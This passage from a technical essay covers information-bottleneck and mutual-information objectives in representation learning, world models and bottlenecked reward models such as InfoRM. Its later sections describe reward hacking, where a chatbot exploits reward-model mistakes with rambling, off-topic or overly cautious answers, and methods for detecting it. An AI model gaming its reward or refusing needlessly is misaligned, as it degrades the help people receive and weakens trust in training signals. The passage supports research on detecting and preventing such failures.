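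Tonmoy then kept the same clips but replaced their captions with 16 standard ones that described only the tone of voice. Emotion accuracy rose from 22% to 31%, with a gain in all three training runs. On a second set of recordings, with less scripted speech, the gain was only 2 percentage points. Tonmoy acknowledges that the new captions resemble class labels, so the experiment changes more than the difficulty of the matching task. Even so, it shows that a model may not learn a feature named in every caption if it can match clips to captions without it. A model trained on captions that always mention a hazard could fail to learn the hazard for the same reason.

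Making the matching task harder can also backfire. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained image–text models on chest X-rays and their reports. Many reports are true of more than one X-ray. For example, "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) describes every patient without that condition. Standard training still treats every report in the batch as wrong except the one paired with the X-ray. Once a model has learned the medical findings, it can lower its loss further only by using incidental details, such as markers on the image. As training continued, the loss kept falling while accuracy at locating an enlarged heart dropped from 0.394 to 0.213.

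With a batch of 1,024, the models learned almost nothing. Larger batches help in the 16-bit example because the false matches differ in a feature worth learning, but these reports often have the same findings. Gao and colleagues instead counted a report as a positive whenever its statements agreed with the X-ray's own report. This largely stopped the late decline, and training remained stable with batches of up to 2,048.

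## Which mutual-information objectives keep what an agent needs

So far, we have judged a representation by whether a classifier can read a property from it. An agent, such as the software that drives a car, uses its representation to choose actions, so it needs the features that affect which action is best. In reinforcement learning, the standard framework for such problems, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that here depends only on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the most reward in the long run. The state is the encoder's input, so we write it as X and its code as Z. We write the action as U, and the next state and its code as X′ and Z′.

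*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of sufficiency. A code is sufficient for representing the best policy if any two states with the same code have the same best action. It is sufficient for learning that policy if the two states also have the same Q-value for every action. The Q-value Q*(x,u) is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

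The second condition is stricter. Suppose the best action is to drive on, whether the road is dry or icy. A code that doesn't distinguish the two roads can still represent the best policy on both. But the icy road has a lower value, and an agent using this code cannot learn to avoid turning onto it. An earlier theorem shows that Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience) finds the best policy from any code that meets the second condition.

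The encoder trains before anyone has chosen a task, so Rakelly and colleagues require the code to work for every possible reward function. They call an objective sufficient only if every code that maximises it meets this requirement. An objective therefore fails if even one of these codes loses information needed for some reward function, although training might happen to find another that keeps it.

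### Predicting the next state from the state and the action

The first objective, forward information, is

I(Z′; Z,U).

The forward-information objective favors codes in which the current state and action together predict the next state. Rakelly and colleagues prove that this objective is sufficient for every reward function.

The proof uses the data processing inequality. The code Z comes from X, and Z′ comes from X′, so I(Z′;Z,U) cannot exceed I(X′;X,U), the value for a code that copies the state. A code that reaches this maximum must satisfy I(X′;X|Z,U) = 0, meaning the full state adds nothing to what the code and the action reveal about the next state. Two states with the same code must then have the same next-state probabilities after every action. All future reward depends on the next state, so every action has the same value in both.

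The drawback is that the code keeps everything predictable, including what no task needs. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a car whose code has to represent objects nowhere near the road. The code can drop only what doesn't help predict the next state, such as random noise that changes at every step.

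The guarantee can also fail if the reward depends on the action itself. For example, a chatbot's advice might hurt someone without affecting anything the user types next. If the penalty depends on both the advice and the request, a code can maximise forward information without keeping the detail that made the request dangerous.

### Leaving out the action

The second objective leaves out the action and maximises I(Z′;Z), where Z′ may also be the code of a later state. Contrastive predictive coding does this when its two views are an agent's earlier and later observations.

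Rakelly and colleagues use an example with four states to show that this objective is not sufficient. From states 0 and 3, the agent can move to state 1 or 2, but the actions have opposite effects in the two states, so turning left leads from state 0 to state 2 and from state 3 to state 1. From states 1 and 2, the agent can move to state 0 or 3. Only state 2 gives a reward, and the training data come from an agent that picks its actions at random.

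With a separate code for each state, the next code has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the current code leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(Z′;Z) is 1 bit. Merging states 0 and 3 lowers the entropy of the next code to 1.5 bits. It also lowers the remaining uncertainty to 0.5 bits, because states 1 and 2 now always lead to the merged code. I(Z′;Z) is still 1 bit, so the objective doesn't penalise the merger. The forward-information objective does, because forward information falls from 2 bits to 1.

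An agent with the merged code can't tell which way to turn. The policy Rakelly and colleagues computed from this code earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy. In principle, the agent could avoid the problem by always returning to state 0 and then turning left. But both actions in state 2 lead to the same merged code, so the agent estimates the same value for each and has no reason to prefer the one that leads to state 0.

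More generally, this objective can lose any part of the state that depends only on the latest action. If a driver switches the headlights on and off at random, their current setting doesn't help predict the next one, so the representation can omit it. If it does, an agent using that representation can't learn a later task that requires headlights in the rain. The problem disappears if both the environment and the policy that collects the data are deterministic, because the state then already determines the action.

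Other work finds that the action matters too. In *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020), agents that used the action to predict the future did better on most tasks than agents that predicted it without the action. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the related point that models that learn only from video can learn which events tend to follow each other without learning what a different action would have caused.

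### Predicting the action

The third objective, inverse information, is

I(U; Z′|Z).

The inverse-dynamics objective rewards representations that make it possible to infer which action the agent took between two states. It is appealing because such a representation can discard parts of the scene the agent cannot influence. *EnvRL* (2026) still uses this method, training agents to predict both the next state and the action that led to it.

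However, an agent may need to know about things it cannot influence. In Rakelly and colleagues' example, a car at a traffic light can stop or go, and the right choice depends on the colour of the light. Suppose red and green are equally likely and the training data contain random actions. Whether the car moved reveals the action completely, so inverse information is 1 bit even if the code omits the colour. A code that merges red and green therefore maximises the objective, but a car that relies on it can do no better than guess. In the paper's abstract version of this example, the resulting policy again earned 0.5 instead of 1.0.

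Requiring the code to predict the current reward as well doesn't force it to keep the colour. While the car is waiting to choose, the reward is the same at red and at green, so the merged code predicts it perfectly. The colour affects only the reward the car gets after it acts. The code would have to keep the colour if the objective also included the information that the code and the action together give about the next reward, which in this example is 1 bit with the colour and zero without it.

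Data from careful drivers can make the problem worse. Suppose the driver obeys the light nine times in ten. If the code includes the colour, only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action remain for the next state to resolve. Without the colour, a full bit remains, so the formula gives a higher score to the code that drops it. In practice, engineers usually train a network to predict the action from the codes for the current and next states, and by that measure it makes no difference whether the code includes the colour.

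### A falling fruit and a gripper

Rakelly and colleagues tested the three objectives on images from a simple video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch a falling fruit. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that needed to be open to catch the fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions from random play, trained an encoder with each objective, froze it and then trained agents on its codes. They repeated the tests with randomly placed coloured circles in the background. The table gives the error in predicting the fruit's position or the gripper's setting from the codes. For the gripper, random guessing would give an error of about 0.5.

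| Property | Background | Objective without a guarantee | Its error | Error with forward information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Plain | Inverse information | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Fruit | Circles | Inverse information | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Gripper | Plain | States without actions | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gripper | Circles | States without actions | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The codes lost the features that the theory predicts, since the agent doesn't control the fruit and the gripper's setting depends entirely on the latest action. Agents trained on the inverse codes learned more slowly and earned less reward than those trained on the forward codes. Agents whose codes lacked the gripper could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

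The fruit result depends partly on an information bottleneck that Rakelly and colleagues added to the inverse objective. They compressed the code as far as they could without making the action harder to predict. Without this compression, the network might have kept the fruit. The representation lost the gripper even without a bottleneck. Forward information was better in every comparison, but its error on the gripper was still substantial, at 0.25 to 0.30.

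In another test, Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict the optimal Q-values directly from each code. The average error was about the same for good and bad codes, yet the resulting policies differed greatly. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour a lot. The average error can therefore look acceptable even when the code has lost something the agent needs.

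The proofs assume that the training data cover every state, that the networks can model every distribution exactly, and that training finds a true maximum. The negative results are stronger for this, because an objective that fails under ideal conditions has no guarantee under worse ones, but the positive result may not hold when the assumptions fail. Rakelly and colleagues note that a network of limited size might use its capacity on a complex moving background and miss the fruit, even with forward information. This did not happen in their test with moving circles.

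### Learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, so that the agent can compare plans before acting. Many recent world models predict the next code instead of the next image, a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. This resembles forward information, which can also be written as

H(Z′) − H(Z′|Z,U).

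But a low prediction error only makes the second term small. If the encoder gives every image the same code, prediction is perfect but forward information is zero. Designers therefore add another loss to prevent this collapse, and which loss they choose affects which features survive.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent collapse by also predicting the action. When they trained a model on images of one dot that the agent moved and another that moved at random, the code left out the random dot. On a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, planning with their method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar model that spread its codes into a Gaussian distribution instead of predicting the action.

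The code was worse at representing things the agent affected only indirectly. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear probe of the code explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for the Gaussian model. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that later tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for background clutter, but an agent may also need information about things it cannot control, such as a traffic light.

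In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) split the code into controllable and uncontrollable parts and plan with only the controllable part. They trained the models on images with two rectangles moving along the edges. Their model then reached a target with a simulated arm 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the sensorimotor model and 7% for the Gaussian one. Without the rectangles, it did worse than both, succeeding 61% of the time, compared with 66% for the sensorimotor model and 86% for the Gaussian one. The method assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues point out that a person working beside the robot would violate this assumption. The planner would then lack the information it needs to avoid hurting that person.

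Rewards can prevent such losses if the model also predicts the effects of actions. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts both the next code and the current reward in an environment without randomness. It proves that if both errors reach zero, two observations must have different codes whenever some sequence of actions, taken from each, would lead to different rewards. So if the reward penalises driving through a red light, red and green lights must have different codes. Adding reward prediction to the inverse objective gave no such guarantee.

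Yu and colleagues tested this on images containing zero to eight objects. The actions added or removed an object, and only one count earned a reward. The codes formed nine clusters, one per count, although the reward had only two values. Decoders could not recover the objects' colours, shapes or positions. With next-code prediction alone, all the codes collapsed into one cluster.

The theorem covers only distinctions that affect the chosen reward, and real training doesn't reach zero error. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained world models on images that depended on four hidden variables and a more conspicuous distractor. The model's code explained only 10% of the variation in the four variables when the model had to predict a reward that combined them into one number, but 76% when it had to predict all four. As the number of independent targets rose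 from one to four, so did the number of readable variables. Giving a single target more weight didn't have this effect. In a different environment, where every image clearly showed the four variables, learning to reconstruct the images was enough to keep them all.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, learn a small code for each task instead of one that works for every reward. The code is meant to contain the variables that directly affect the reward and those that influence them one step earlier. Read literally, this definition leaves out a danger that takes several steps to affect the reward. Feng and colleagues also address the assumption that the data cover every state by having the agent deliberately try actions that reveal hidden properties, such as lifting two cubes to find out which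 is heavier.

A network may not learn a feature that improves prediction only slightly. In another experiment, Vakalis hid a number that stayed fixed throughout each episode and could be inferred only by comparing successive images. A simple calculation on the images explained 81% of the number's variation, but probes did not detect it in world models trained to predict what came next. Using it would have reduced their loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the number as a training target, one model's code explained 78% of the number's variation. A second model memorised its training episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight.

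## When a safety-relevant feature is guaranteed to survive

The world models in the last experiment learned a hidden number only when it was a training target. We can't make every property that might matter a target, so we need to know which properties an encoder must keep to predict its existing target. For an ideal encoder, we can answer this exactly using only p(y|x), the distribution over targets given each input.

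### The exact condition

Suppose the representation Z is sufficient for Y, and two inputs x and x′ can both produce the code z. Someone who knows the input learns nothing more about Y from the code, so their prediction is p(y|x). Because Z is sufficient, someone who knows the code learns nothing more from the input, so that same prediction is also p(y|z). The argument applies equally to x′, and therefore

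p(y|x) = p(y|z) = p(y|x′).

In a sufficient representation, inputs can share a code only if they predict the same distribution over targets, p(y|x). Suppose the input fully determines a hazard S, and inputs that differ in S always differ in p(y|x). Then harmful and harmless inputs never share a code, so every sufficient representation keeps enough information to determine S.

The guarantee fails if some harmful input has the same p(y|x) as some harmless one. An encoder that outputs the probabilities p(y|x) is sufficient, and it gives both inputs the same code. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* notes that these probabilities can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that, for encoders without noise, the minimal sufficient representations are exactly the sufficient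 ones with this property. A copy of the input would still keep S, but a minimal representation merges the two inputs.

The hazard can affect the label for every topic and still fail this test. Suppose annotators record only whether they would flag a request and are more suspicious of chemistry than of cooking.

| Request | Harmful? | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cooking | No | 20% |
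| Harmful cooking | Yes | 50% |
| Harmless chemistry | No | 50% |
| Harmful chemistry | Yes | 80% |

Within each topic, harm raises the chance of a flag by 30 percentage points. But harmful cooking requests and harmless chemistry requests are equally likely to be flagged, so a minimal sufficient code merges them. If the four kinds of request are equally common, the code keeps only half of the one bit of information about harm. If the annotators had recorded topic and hazard in separate tags, each kind of request would have a different distribution of tags, and every sufficient code would keep S, even if the tags contained some errors.

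### Rare hazards and small errors

The condition requires exact sufficiency, which real training doesn't reach. To see how much a small shortfall matters, let R be everything in the input apart from S. The information about the target splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(S;Y|R).

An encoder that keeps the features R and drops the safety-relevant feature S loses I(S;Y|R) bits of information about the target Y. This loss cannot exceed H(S), so if S marks a hazard present in one input per thousand, the loss is at most about 0.0114 bits.

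Ordinary measurement error can hide a loss of this size. Suppose the label includes a topic tag that annotators get wrong one time in ten. Even the best predictor has a log loss of 0.15 bits when the tag is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. Over 10,000 test examples, the standard error of the average is about 0.0095 bits, nearly as large as the effect of dropping the hazard. Comparing two encoders on the same examples removes much of this noise, as does measuring the loss on the hazard tag separately.

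If the target Y determines S, a code that loses δ bits about Y loses at most δ bits about S, so a small enough loss still guarantees that some information about S survives. With δ = 0.004, the code keeps at least 0.0074 of the 0.0114 bits about S. Once δ reaches 0.0114, it may keep none.

An encoder that falls short of the optimum can also keep a hazard that the optimum would drop. *Source-Side Sufficiency* proves that an encoder whose objective is within δ nats of the best possible value uses at most δ nats to encode differences between inputs with the same p(y|x). A hazard present in one in a thousand inputs has an entropy of only 0.0079 nats, so an encoder 0.01 nats from the optimum could encode it fully or not at all.

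The exact optimum can keep a rare feature while dropping a common one. If we add a hazard tag with no errors to the topic tag with 10% errors, the topic still enters the code at β = 1.56, but by Wu and colleagues' formula the hazard enters at β = 1, however rare it is. At β = 1.3, the optimal code therefore stores only the hazard, which takes 0.0114 bits, and leaves out the topic, which has about 88 times the entropy. A rare feature adds little information about the target but also takes little storage. Rarity is a problem in practice because the errors of a training run don't shrink in the same way.

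### Cues that stand in for the hazard

Suppose every harmful request in the training data contains a certain phrase and no harmless request does. A code that records only whether the phrase is present then identifies every harmful request, so it satisfies the exact condition and I(Z;S) = H(S). If people later word harmful requests differently, and the phrase's presence becomes independent of whether a request is harmful, the same encoder gives I(Z;S) = 0. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that occur in training.

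The cue doesn't have to be perfect. If the hazard appears in one request per thousand, and the phrase appears in 95% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, a code with only the phrase lacks about 0.0008 bits of information about S. Keeping the hazard itself would improve prediction by at most that much.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied whether compression can help a model ignore such cues. They assume the training data come from several environments, such as photographs from different places. The invariance principle is to use only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

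In one published example, a lasting binary feature determines the label, and a binary cue agrees with that feature 90% of the time. A code that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Either one alone has an entropy of 1 bit, but only the lasting feature predicts the label without error, so the smallest error-free code keeps only that feature. Requiring invariance alone doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier can give the cue some weight without making an error in any training environment. If the cue always agreed with the lasting feature, a code with only the cue would be just as small and accurate.

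Compression can also favour the cue. Suppose the label indicates whether two lasting bits differ but is wrong 20% of the time, and the cue is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. The cue predicts the label better than the two lasting bits do, and storing it takes one bit instead of two. But if the cue's error rate varies between environments, the invariance principle excludes it.

Ahuja and colleagues generalised both examples to linear models. A bottleneck finds the lasting features when they contain all the input's information about the label, but invariance alone can fail in this case. If the cue adds information about the label, invariance finds the lasting features and a bottleneck alone fails. Combining the two methods works in both cases. The table shows percentage accuracy on test data in which the cues had changed.

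| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour adds nothing about the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The digit results fit the theory well. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did best, though results varied a good deal between runs. Ahuja and colleagues penalised the variance of the representation as a substitute for its entropy, so these experiments test an approximation of the entropy penalty.

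They also proved a limit on all deterministic training algorithms. Suppose the lasting features in the training data fall into two groups with a gap between them. Several boundaries through the gap then fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can identify the true one. If new inputs can fall in the gap, none of these algorithms guarantees the lowest possible error on them. A model trained only on blatant hazards and plainly innocent requests therefore has no such guarantee for borderline requests, whatever its objective.

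### Do outcome rewards select shortcuts?

Many language models learn to reason from a reward that depends only on the final answer. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards favour shortcuts over reasoning. Its theorem assumes that, on the training data, the reward is independent of the reasoning feature once the shortcut is known, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, training "admits" a representation that contains the shortcut and no further information about the reasoning.

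Given the independence assumption, the exact condition implies that this representation exists. Inputs with the same shortcut have the same reward distribution, so a sufficient representation can merge them. The claim that training will produce this representation rather than one with both features relies on the second assumption and an appeal to simplicity bias. Chen and colleagues call the bottleneck in their argument a "conceptual surrogate", since the actual training loss has no compression term.

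The experiment tested three models on 472 mathematics problems, both as written and with a rule changed in the prompt, such as doing addition before multiplication. With outcome rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79% to 44% when the rule changed. With rewards for each step, it fell only from 81% to 73%. But the usual order of operations isn't a misleading cue, because it is the correct method for ordinary problems. The experiment shows that the models handle changed rules badly, but it doesn't test whether either assumption held during training.

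Linear probes on the outcome-trained models detected the usual meaning of an arithmetic symbol almost perfectly, but detected the meaning assigned in the prompt at close to chance in every layer. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the reasoning feature being screened off. But the probes came from a single run per model, and a linear probe can miss information that the state contains. The benefit of step rewards is easier to explain. They give the model a richer target, so fewer inputs predict the same thing and can share a code.

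Outcome rewards don't always produce shortcuts. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a small Transformer that receives two chains of linked points and has to name the end of the chain containing a given starting point. The model could earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain. They proved that training on the final answer alone instead leads it to follow the chain link by link, and that this method extends to longer chains. The proof requires enough easy examples that start near the end of the chain. Without them, the model learns essentially nothing even after exponentially many steps. This task has no easy misleading cue, so the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, but it shows that the theorem's assumptions need checking for each data set.

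A model can also fail on new inputs without having learned a shortcut. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for finding several inputs that a given string function would turn into a given output. On unseen functions of the same difficulty, the model worked backwards step by step in 85% of its answers and was about 90% accurate. On the three hardest test sets, it worked backwards in less than 50% of its answers as it began guessing whole strings, and its accuracy fell as low as 6%. Adding functions with only one solution to the training nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems, although these tasks resembled the test less closely.

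Chen and colleagues' account fits some cases better. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), small models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about other people's beliefs steadily improved on the data sets used in training but did not improve on others.

The direct test for a stand-in is to collect inputs where the cue and the hazard disagree. If these inputs are added to the training data with correct labels, the two features predict different targets, and the exact condition again favours keeping the hazard. The inputs need to be fairly common, because if the cue fails on only one harmful request in 20, a code that keeps the cue instead of the hazard loses almost no information about the target.

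### Counting harm as well as surprise

If a code is exactly sufficient, it doesn't matter which mistakes are more harmful. *Source-Side Sufficiency* points out that a sufficient summary is as useful as the full input in every decision problem about the target. Differences in harm matter once a code has to lose information, because mutual information ranks the losses by how much they increase surprise, not by how much harm they do.

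*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, published in February 2026, values a code by the decisions it improves. Someone chooses an action a, the target turns out to be y, and the cost is ℓ(y,a). The value of the code is the drop in expected cost when the person can see Z before choosing:

V(Z) = minₐ E[ℓ(Y,a)] − E[ minₐ E[ℓ(Y,a)|Z] ].

The encoder minimises I(X;Z) − βV(Z), where V(Z) is how much observing Z reduces the expected loss of the best action. If the action is to assign a probability to each target and the loss is log loss, V(Z) equals I(Z;Y) and the objective is the ordinary information bottleneck. If the action is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error, V(Z) is the expected reduction in the variance of that number. Every V(Z) defined this way obeys the data processing inequality.

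The algorithm also resembles the one from 1999, but it assigns an input to codes according to the average loss from acting on each code's prediction, whereas the original used the KL divergence. Like the original, it can settle on an inferior solution. In an example with three inputs and two codes, the choice of loss changed the encoder even though both versions stored about 0.25 nats. The third input went to the first code 78% of the time with mutual information and 94% of the time with squared error.

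As an example of unequal losses, suppose an assistant has to decide whether a request concerns chemistry or cooking, and whether to answer or refuse. Getting the topic wrong incurs a loss of 1, and so does refusing a harmless request. The topics are equally common, one request in a thousand is harmful, and harmfulness is independent of topic. Knowing the topic reduces the average loss by 0.5 per request, because a guess would be wrong half the time. The value of knowing whether a request is harmful depends on the loss from answering a harmful one.

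| Cost of answering a harmful request | Best policy without S | Its average cost | Value of knowing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer everything | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | Answer everything | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 500 | Answer everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | Refuse everything | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The mutual information is the same in every row, at 0.0114 bits for the hazard and 1 bit for the topic. When the penalty for missing a hazard is 500, the two features are equally valuable, but the hazard takes about a ninetieth as many bits to store. Above a penalty of 999, the value of S stops growing, because an assistant that can't recognise harm does best to refuse everything, and the only benefit of S is then to prevent needless refusals.

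Information about a hazard can also be useless for the decision. If a harmful answer carries a loss of 100, refusing is better only when the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 101. Suppose a code raises that probability from 0.1% to 0.5% for some requests and lowers it for the rest. The code carries information about S, but the assistant still answers every request, so V(Z) is zero for this decision.

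Someone has to specify the loss for each action and outcome. Tishby and colleagues introduced the bottleneck partly to avoid choosing a distortion function, and a loss table brings that choice back. For safety this seems worth accepting, since otherwise frequency determines which features survive. But no loss table helps if the target doesn't reflect the hazard. If a harmful and a harmless request have the same p(y|x), every action has the same expected loss for both, so separating them doesn't reduce the loss.

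### Adding a term for the hazard

The most direct remedy is to reward the encoder for keeping S, with a weight γ:

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) − γ I(Z;S).

If the input determines S and γ is greater than 1, every optimal code keeps S completely. Suppose a code leaves some uncertainty H(S|Z). Attaching S to the code raises both storage and the information about S by exactly H(S|Z), and it cannot reduce the information about Y. The objective therefore changes by at most (1 − γ)H(S|Z), which is negative, so the original code was not optimal. This holds for any target Y, no matter how rare the hazard is.

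Training needs a quantity that a network can compute. As with the target term in the variational bottleneck, a second classifier q(s|z) predicts S from the code, and

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy.

The designer adds γ times the cross-entropy of predicting S from the code to the training loss. On new data, a cross-entropy far below H(S) also shows that the code contains S. For a one-in-a-thousand hazard, H(S) is 0.0114 bits, which is the cross-entropy of a classifier that ignores the code and always answers 0.1%. A cross-entropy of 0.010 bits would look excellent, but it guarantees only 0.0014 bits of information about S.

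The term requires labelled examples of S. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about 100 harmful ones, so designers may prefer to train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. This raises H(S) to one bit and gives each harmful request 999 times the weight of a harmless one, which crudely accounts for stakes. A code that identifies S without error in the balanced data also does so at the natural frequency, provided that balancing changes only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests.

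Labels bring back some of the earlier problems. If annotators make mistakes, the term rewards information about their labels rather than about S itself, and the weight needed to keep S rises, just as the required β did. If a phrase accompanies every labelled hazard, a code that keeps the phrase satisfies the term perfectly, even if it discards S.

The term also does nothing to preserve information about a hazard that nobody has labelled. Suppose S records requests for help with weapons, and a second hazard, such as a new kind of fraud, affects neither Y nor S. Two requests that differ only in the second hazard give the same predictions for Y and S. The compression term penalizes every stored bit, so the optimal code merges the two requests at any β and γ. Without the compression term, the code could keep the difference, but the objective would not reward keeping it.

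A broader label, such as whether a request could help someone do harm, covers hazards that nobody listed in advance, as long as the annotators recognise them. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this limit by treating human feedback as a two-stage channel, in which people form a judgement and then express it. By the data processing inequality, the feedback cannot carry more information about what people want than the narrower stage can transmit. If there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities and each judgement conveys at most 3 bits, Cao's bound implies that a learner will pick the wrong one at least 60% of the time, however many other examples it has seen. The bound applies to one judgement per case. Several annotators with independent errors can together convey more, but a hazard they all overlook will still be missing from the labels.

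## Bottlenecks in reward models: what was kept and what was lost

To train a chatbot on human preference labels, developers usually first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to raise that score. If the reward model's representation omits information about a hazard, the score can't penalise it. Since 2024, researchers have put bottlenecks into reward models, mainly to stop them from rewarding superficial features such as length. Their experiments give fairly good evidence of how compression affects those features, but weaker evidence of how it affects information about harm.

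### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a label for the one an annotator preferred. The developer takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number r, and trains it with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the preferred response. If that response scores 1 point higher than the other, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31 nats. If it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05 nats.

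Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. If this training continues long enough, the chatbot also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its scores rise while its responses get worse. This is called reward hacking, or over-optimisation. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the score the further the chatbot's word probabilities move from their starting values.

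Many of the mistakes arise because the labels record which response annotators preferred but not why. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators tend to choose the more informative response, which is usually longer. A reward model can therefore predict many labels from length alone. Bullet points, bold type and agreement with the user can become substitutes for quality in the same way.

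A small amount of biased data can teach an ordinary reward model to favor formatting. Li and colleagues added pairs in which a response won only because of its formatting. Pairs favoring bold type made up 0.7% of the data, and pairs favoring lists made up 1.4%. The reward model came to prefer bold responses 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

Information about harm can improve a reward model's predictions much less than information about length. Suppose exactly one response is harmful in 1% of pairs, and annotators choose the harmless one 90% of the time, whatever its length. In the other pairs, they choose the longer response 70% of the time. A reward model that uses only length predicts 69.8% of the labels correctly, and one that also detects harm predicts 70.2%. Length provides about 0.12 bits of information about each label, and harm adds less than 0.01 bits on average.

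### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, placed a variational information bottleneck between the language model and the score. The language model turns each response into a noisy Gaussian code, and a small network g computes the reward from that code. The training loss is

L = average of ( −log P(preferred response wins) + λ (KL₁ + KL₂) ),

where the probability comes from the rewards g(z₁) and g(z₂), and each KL term is the compression penalty for one response. Here λ is the weight on compression, which Miao and colleagues call β. Their best setting was a code of 128 coordinates with λ = 0.1, equivalent to a weight of 10 on the target term.

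The first test of InfoRM was a simulation in which over-optimisation could be measured directly. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators and labelled 20,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. With an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the learned score kept rising late in training while the simulated annotators' score fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. A KL penalty also helped the ordinary model, but a strong penalty limited its improvement.

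In a test with real preference data, GPT-4 compared responses from chatbots trained with each reward model. On prompts asking for help, the InfoRM chatbot won 54.5% of comparisons against the ordinary one and lost 12.0%. On harmlessness prompts, many of which try to elicit dangerous responses, it won 54.2% and lost 13.3%.

Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck improves the reward model by removing information irrelevant to human preferences. As evidence, they show that chatbots trained with InfoRM write much shorter responses. But if longer responses are preferred more often in the training data, length is relevant in the technical sense, because it helps predict the label. A bottleneck removes information about length only if it improves prediction too little for the amount of storage it takes. The same rule applies to information about harm.

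### Reward hacking as an outlier

The compressed code also offers a way to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues took a chatbot's responses from before and after reinforcement learning, passed them through InfoRM, and asked GPT-4 to identify the hacked ones, meaning those that were too cautious, off topic, or long and repetitive. Most hacked responses had codes far from those of the original chatbot's responses. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal states were a much less reliable sign of hacking.

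In Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the researchers measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the original chatbot's responses. The distance counts each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A shift of 0.5 is large where codes normally vary by 0.1, and trivial where they vary by 2. If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with 128 coordinates, an ordinary response has a squared distance of about 128, and only one in a hundred exceeds about 168. The share of responses beyond such a threshold serves as an alarm during training. It stays low at first and rises sharply when hacking begins.

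Miao and colleagues also use this distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning, subtracting γD(z) from the reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. A KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, whereas this one lets the chatbot change its wording freely as long as D(z) stays small.

The alarm and the penalty both depend on what the code contains. If a harmful response and a harmless one have the same code, they are the same distance from the mean, so neither method can distinguish them. GPT-4's definition of hacking did not include harmful content, so the experiments show that the code exposes rambling and needless refusals, but not whether it exposes harmful content.

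### Weaker results on harmlessness prompts

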